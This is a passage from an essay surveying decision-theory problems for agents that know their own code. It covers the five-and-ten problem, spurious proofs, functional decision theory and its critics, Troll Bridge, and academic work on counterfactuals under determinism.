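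The first step blocks the spurious proof just by being in the code. If PA proved *P*, it would prove two different payoffs for taking the ten, $0 from *P* and $10 from the genuine proof. These contradict each other, so PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The first step would then make the agent take it and receive $10, so *P* would be false. Line 2 of the derivation therefore fails, and only the genuine payoffs remain.

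The rule ensures that the agent can't prove what it will do before it acts. This is a formal version of the uncertainty that Yudkowsky and Kapitan thought a deliberator needs. However, people seem able to deliberate without it. Someone who is certain they will take the $10 still knows that the other note would bring $5, just as Hieronymi's prospective parent can weigh reasons for an adoption she already expects. Slepnev's agent needs the uncertainty because it has only the weak "if" for reasoning about actions it won't take.

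Benson-Tilsen showed that the rule is hard to avoid within his model. Starting the search for every action with the highest possible payoff has the same effect as playing chicken, and he proved that no other search order guarantees the best result. Slepnev's 2010 agent had some of this protection, because it used the largest figure it found. But it needed an arbitrary limit on proof length, without which it might have stopped at a spurious proof before reaching the genuine one.

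Benson-Tilsen was dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. No real computer has a halting oracle, so the model is at best a definition of a good choice.

The rule can also give odd answers. Suppose action 2 pays $5, and action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. If the agent took action 1, no such proof could exist, so it would get $10. Yet a close variant of Slepnev's agent takes action 2. This is because PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if there is such a proof and playing chicken makes the agent take the action anyway, in which case action 1 pays nothing.

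Another limit bears more directly on free will. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that chooses among High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. They use a proof-searching algorithm to find which option would be best for that program. PA proves that the program never picks Medium, so it also proves that if the program picks Medium, it gets 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Playing chicken doesn't help, because the algorithm controls only its own output.

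So proof search gives at most a first-person "could". When we ask whether Luke could have gone outside, or whether the woman at the orphanage could have stayed there, we are asking about somebody else's choice, and usually a past one. Most judgments about praise and blame are of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein call the suppositions involved *counterpossibles*, meaning counterfactuals that are logically impossible, and doubt that there is any satisfactory general way to reason about them.

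### Agents inside the world they reason about

Demski and Garrabrant present the five-and-ten problem as one of many difficulties for "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they act on. The paper version of the series, *Embedded Agency* (2019), introduces Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, without having to think about himself. The travel program is in the same position. Emmy, however, lives in the world she is trying to change, so the action she takes is also a fact about that world.

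Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. If Emmy is certain that she won't take action *A*, then P(*A*) = 0, and her probability of any result *B* given *A* is

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* & *A*) / P(*A*) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Leaving a little room for error makes it defined but not sensible. Suppose you almost always take the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged your circuits. You would then expect going right to be a disaster, because you would be insane. If that is your only reason for going left, something has gone wrong.

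The cosmic ray resembles the small departure from natural law that Lewis imagined occurring just before a person chooses differently. But a program's output, unlike a person's act, is a mathematical fact about its code, so a departure from the laws of physics could only make the machine run the program incorrectly, not make the same program return something else. In Newcomb's problem, a fault in your own hardware would not change the prediction, so this kind of counterfactual would favour taking both boxes.

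An agent might instead learn from experience by occasionally trying an action at random. This often works, provided the agent can't predict when it will do so, but a random act may have different results from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire an applicant who steals routinely. An agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that it should steal routinely.

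Without such experiments, an agent may never correct a false belief about an action it avoids. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds this problem in agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities over time. Even these agents are not guaranteed to learn to take the ten, because they can't observe the results of actions they don't take.

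Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to have much trouble inferring their own actions. They use the problem to show that nobody understands how agents work out the consequences of actions they won't take, even when everything about the world is known. People somehow make the right choice. You might say that you would have to be blind to take the $5, but you would still take the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 and end up taking the $5 because of it.

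Demski and Garrabrant also consider the answer that counterfactuals are subjective and that agents invent them. Yudkowsky had said something similar when he placed possibility in the map. They reply that this doesn't dissolve the mystery, because intelligent agents still do *something* to decide. Yudkowsky's work is unfinished by the standard of *Dissolving the Question*, because he explained why several actions feel open before a decision, but not how a mind that is part of its own map should work out what each action would lead to.

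LessWrong's page on *Spurious Counterfactuals*, which Demski last edited in June 2022, still describes avoiding this trap as a goal of embedded agency research. In another LessWrong post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent calculates how a copy of itself would fare if that copy took the ten immediately on reaching this particular decision, rather than what follows if the agent itself takes the ten.

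## Proposals since the five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own code still has to evaluate taking the banknote that it will leave on the table. Yudkowsky co-wrote one of the later proposals for doing this. Academic decision theorists studied the same difficulty for people who believe in determinism, asking what such a person should suppose about the past and the laws of nature when considering an act that the two together rule out. Neither they nor the critics of Yudkowsky's later theory were discussing his 2008 essays, so applying any of this work to the essays takes a further step.

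### Changing what a function returns

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the idea of timeless decision theory that a decision is the output of a computation, which they describe as a fixed mathematical function. They compare their theory with causal decision theory by means of an operation called *do*, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. If *V* is the value of the outcome and *f* is the output of the agent's decision function, the two theories choose the action *a* that maximises:

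Causal: E(*V* | do(*act* = *a*))

Functional: E(*V* | do(*f* = *a*))

Only the second operation also changes the predictions that someone made by working out *f*.

The functional theory does not preserve every correlation. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so the theory holds it fixed and recommends smoking to those who like it.

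Causal and functional decision theory disagree about what a woman in Damascus should do when Death has promised to collect her tomorrow. Death predicts perfectly where she will be. Fleeing to Aleppo would cost her the equivalent of $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist imagines changing cities while Death's appointment stays the same, so whichever city she expects to be in, the other looks safer. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would also refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her a real 50% chance of escape, because she already calculates that she has at least that chance without it. A functional decision theorist stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000, or buys the coin if someone offers it.

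### Supposing that arithmetic is different

For a given input, *f* has only one possible output. Supposing it returned another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory is the lack of a good account of such suppositions. They assume the agent already has a diagram of how each logical fact depends on the others, and say that working out how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem in the area.

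They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false. But those mathematicians do not know that the conjecture is true. An agent that follows the theory in Newcomb's problem is almost certain that it will take one box, and it still has to suppose that it takes two.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published objections he had made as a referee for a journal that rejected the paper. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and so prove that there isn't one. If we treat *f* the same way, supposing the wrong output makes everything true, so the closed box would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round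 square.

This is the weak "if" of the five-and-ten problem again, and ordinary counterfactuals do not solve it. Timothy Williamson points out in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that the orthodox theory makes every counterfactual with an impossible first part true. Whales could not have been fish, so the theory makes it true both that if they were fish they would behave differently and that if they were fish they would behave just as they do.

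Schwarz also asks whether, if we suppose that *f* gave a different answer to one problem, we may still assume that it gives its usual answer to another. If not, the theory could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

He wonders why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*", which could have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar idea because a predictor examines the agent's real function, so we would still have to ask what the predictor would say if that function behaved differently. This objection works only if the real function stays in place. If we suppose that the agent had been running another function all along, the predictor would have examined that one, and nothing impossible follows. The drawback is that the agent would have had a different history.

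In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" until someone supplies the missing account. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. Without the account, nobody can say whether that prediction depends on *f*. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical object computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same. The machines' internal workings don't determine which is the case, because that depends on how people read the display.

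His other main objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times predicted that you would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. Functional decision theory recommends Left even though you know the bomb is there, because if *f* had returned "Left", there would be no bomb. A defender can answer that people who would take Left almost never face a bomb. That is a good reason to be such a person beforehand, but much less clearly a reason to take Left now.

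*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. But an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, still describes the two sides as stuck, with neither willing to give up its intuitions about cases like Bomb.

### The troll under the bridge

An agent can avoid supposing impossible things by relying on what it can prove, and a technique called "playing chicken with the universe" protects such an agent from spurious proofs. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a result by Sam Eisenstat that shows where this protection fails.

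An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it arrives safely, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, this means that the agent crosses and PA, the axioms it reasons with, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if there is a tie. It can then reason as follows:

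1. Suppose that the agent crosses although PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if PA also proves a better payoff for crossing. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for something the agent does, so PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
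5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent wades.

This agent can reasonably wade, because it acts only on proof and cannot prove that PA is consistent. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge *would* have blown up. The same kind of certainty misleads an agent that weighs probabilities. This second agent plays chicken by crossing at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent sure that crossing ends badly, so it would wade even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. In another version, an agent that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

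One reader thought the reasoning was sensible, since an agent that would cross the bridge only after making a mistake should not cross. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging that only someone mad would play it. A player who starts by assuming "I would have to be mad to play this" may avoid a good move merely because they always avoid it.

So the agent needs the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule exposes it to this one. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski mentions an easy solution: give the agent a separate notion of what would happen if it acted. Causal decision theory and functional decision theory both have such a notion, but someone still has to define it.

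### Different code, or no fact at all

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) concerns a robot that learns that its source code is A. The robot takes action X, feeling that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and, as expected, gets X. Taylor asks what would have happened if the robot had taken Y.

Taylor's first answer is that there is no fact of the matter. While the robot was deciding, it did not know its own output, so it could ask what would follow from each action. Once it knows its output, the question no longer applies. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that possibility is in the map. Taylor later found this answer unsatisfactory because agents who know different things will judge the same choice differently, which makes it hard for one agent to say whether another chose well. Proof search has the same limit because its "could"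 is first-person.

The second answer is that nothing impossible would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Its programmers would have written different code, say B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked.

In the comments, Demski objected that this changes too much. Suppose the robot has learned from long experience that the left-hand path gives a reward of 10. A robot that went right after the same experience would have a very different program, and the likeliest world containing such a robot might be one where going right gives a reward of 100. The original robot would then go right for a reward that doesn't exist in its own world. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine code designed to prefer the left returning "right". Even if so, the robot still needs a sensible estimate of the reward for going right.

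In *Decisions*, Chris Leong attributes the problem to two assumptions we make without philosophical reflection. He argues that we assume our choices are unsettled until we make them, and that the past is the same whichever choice we make. Under determinism we cannot keep both assumptions. Leong has also argued on LessWrong that the justification for counterfactuals is circular. We justify using them by pointing out that agents who use them do better than they otherwise would, which is itself a counterfactual. If he is right, nobody can finish the stack trace that Yudkowsky set as homework without using a counterfactual, and Yudkowsky's own definition of "could" already uses one, since it contains a "would".

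### Betting on the past

Supporters of functional decision theory often reply that causal decision theory needs impossible suppositions too. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* denies this, because causal decision theory holds fixed how things depend on your act but does not hold fixed the initial conditions of the universe, so it never has to imagine that those conditions determine one act while you perform another.

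In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed poses a problem about Suzie, a determinist who believes that she is free to take either of two bets on a proposition *P*. *P* is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

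Suzie cannot affect yesterday, so causal decision theory uses the same probability *p* for *P* whichever bet it is evaluating:

Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is. But if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false and she loses $1 instead of winning $10, and if she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before choosing, so causal decision theory recommends a certain loss over a certain gain.

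Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as news about the world, recommends Bet 2.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, Schwarz finds two faults in how the problem is usually stated. Taken literally, *P* seems to be under Suzie's control, because if she took Bet 1, the state of the world yesterday would not have been one that causes her to take Bet 2. And if the bookmaker pays out by watching which bet she takes, her winnings depend on her act and not on the past. To avoid both faults, *P* should describe past states of the world directly, without mentioning what they cause. Schwarz thinks the repaired case is so similar to Newcomb's problem that he leans towards the causal theorist's answer.

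### Striking out what the laws forbid

James Joyce defends causal decision theory by denying that Suzie faces a decision. In his view, if each possible state of the world in a problem allows only one act, the agent is finding out what she will do rather than choosing it. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that people in such situations can still need advice. In one of their cases, two possible pasts both determine that you take a bet, which loses 100 in the first and wins 200 in the second. Barbara is practically certain of the first past and Ian of the second. Telling them both that what they do makes no difference would ignore Barbara's obvious reason to refuse and Ian's to accept.

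One proposal keeps causal decision theory but deletes some outcomes before applying it. In its example, Simone can bet on a claim about the past that she is 99% sure is true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, so the bet looks worth $9,899.90 on average. But she knows that if the claim is true, it and the laws of nature together determine that she will not bet. She could therefore win the car only if something broke those laws. If she bets and the laws hold, the claim is false and she loses $10.

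The agent should therefore ignore every combination of act and past that would break a law, rescale the remaining probabilities, and calculate as usual. For Suzie, this leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone is able to bet, in whatever sense compatibilists prefer, and deny only that this ability gives her any reason to count the car.

The rule is less clear when someone is only 99% sure that a past determines her act. If the rule requires certainty, it recommends Bet 1 again when Suzie has even a slight doubt. If high confidence is enough, the threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave this open.

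They also want their theory to recommend both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can. A hard case would be one where you know that the predictor calculated your choice from the past and the laws of nature. You would then also know that taking both boxes and finding the million would break a law. The rule seems to delete that outcome and recommend one box, as functional decision theory does.

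Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) goes further in combining the rival theories. His account gives more weight to evidential reasoning the more confident you are that facts outside your influence determine your act.

### Betting on the laws

Schwarz considers a bet about the laws themselves the harder problem. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a very wide class of theories cannot get both kinds of bet right by causal standards. These theories evaluate an act by supposing that you perform it and averaging over what might then be the case.

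Suppose you think it more likely than not that certain deterministic laws hold, and call this claim *D*. In the first problem, you want only to speak the truth, and raising your hand affirms *D*, so clearly you should raise it. In the second problem, let *H* be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with *D*, entails that you raise your hand. You badly want *H* to be true, but you would slightly prefer not to raise your hand. A causal decision theorist says you should keep your hand down, because the state of the world in 1900 is beyond your control.

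Let *a* be the probability that *D* is true supposing you raise your hand, and *n* the probability that *D* is false supposing you don't.

1. The right answer to the first problem requires that *a* > *n*.
2. If you raise your hand and *D* is true, then *H* is true. So on the supposition that you raise it, *H* has a probability of at least *a*.
3. If you don't raise it and *D* is true, then *H* is false. So on the supposition that you don't, *H* has a probability of at most *n*.
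4. *H* is therefore more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand, and if you want *H* badly enough, you should raise it in the second problem too.

Melissa Fusco replies that a causal decision theorist need not start from the same beliefs in both problems when supposing acts. What you expect to do is evidence about the laws, so it can change those beliefs before you choose.

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, traces the trouble to four claims that all seem true:

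- If you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws of nature.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, something that is true would have been false.
- If two things would each have been the case, then whatever they jointly entail would have been the case too.

In a deterministic world, the laws and initial conditions together entail every truth, including the truth about what you chose. The first, second and fourth claims imply that everything would then have been exactly as it is, which contradicts the third.

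Lewis rejected the first claim by allowing a small breach of law just before the choice. Cian Dorr rejects the second and lets the past differ all the way back. Gallow shows that causal decision theory recommends a bad bet on either view. Suppose you are certain that nothing ever breaks the laws. One bet pays $10 if nothing does and $0 otherwise, while another pays $1 if nothing does and $11 otherwise. On Lewis's view, if you take the first bet and get $10, you must think that taking the second would have involved a breach and paid $11. If you take the second and get $1, you must think that the first would have paid nothing. The second bet therefore looks better either way, though you are certain that it pays only $1 and the first pays $10. Dorr's view leads to the same mistake about bets on the initial conditions.

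Gallow gives up the fourth claim. In his counterfactuals, only the causal effects of a choice vary, and these include neither the laws nor the initial conditions. Causal decision theory then recommends the $10 bet in both cases. But two statements about an imagined choice can then each be true while something that follows from them together is false. A planner that chains conclusions together to predict an action's results would need a way to tell which ones it can combine.

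Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also blame the standard way of assessing counterfactuals. One of their remedies uses impossible worlds, so the device that critics found objectionable in functional decision theory has academic supporters too.

### The same options in both fields

A program's code and the truths of arithmetic determine its output, much as the past and the laws of nature determine a person's act in a deterministic world. Most of the proposals therefore have a counterpart in the academic literature on free will.

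| What gives way | For a determined person | For a program that knows its code |
|---|---|---|
| The laws | Lewis: a small breach of natural law | Yudkowsky and Soares: a function with a different output |
| The past | Dorr: a different history | Jessica Taylor: different source code |
| The idea that the choice is independent of the past | Ahmed: the choice is news about the past | Evidential reasoning about one's own output |
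| The combining of suppositions | Gallow | A looser tie between belief and logic, which Demski mentions but does not pursue |

The first pair is the least equal, because Yudkowsky and Soares have more to explain than Lewis had. The laws of nature could perhaps have been different, but 6288 + 1048 could not have had a different sum. In the second pair, Demski's objection to Taylor also bears on Dorr. Once we let the past vary, we need a reason to think it would vary only in ways that don't affect the payoffs.

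### Which bet the essays recommend

The essays do not discuss a case like Suzie's, but they contain enough to work out how Yudkowsky's planner would treat her bets. The planner correctly labels both bets as reachable, but choosing between them also requires knowing what the outcome of each would be.

The method in *Timeless Control* varies the choice while holding the past fixed. It gives Bet 1 the higher payoff whether *P* is true or false, so Suzie loses a dollar if she follows it. *Possibility and Could-ness* defines an outcome as reachable if an available action would lead to it, so the $10 is reachable whenever *P* is true, even though Suzie can prove that she will never receive it.

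His later theory may do better, but that seems to depend on how we state *P*. If *P* is about what yesterday's world would cause, determining whether it is true includes computing Suzie's decision function. Supposing that the function returns "Bet 2" then makes *P* true without changing the arrangement of atoms in yesterday's world. If *P* only describes that arrangement, supposing a different output seems to leave *P* as it was, and the theory recommends Bet 1. Settling this would require the diagram of logical dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to construct.

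So the essays' account of "could" gives a decision maker a list of options. It identifies where the difficulty lies but doesn't provide a general way to value the options the decision maker will reject. This need not trouble a compatibilist about responsibility. As Sandgren and Williamson say of Simone, a person may be able to do something, in a sense that matters for praise and blame, without having any reason to take its consequences into account.

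It also doesn't matter in most decisions. Nobody will pay the woman at the orphanage according to the state of the world a thousand years ago, and a planner can describe the fire, the door and the children without mentioning anything that determines her choice. The method fails when the payoff depends on the facts that determine the choice, or on someone who has used those facts to predict it. People rarely face such decisions, but a program may face them often, because others can copy it, read its code and run it in advance.
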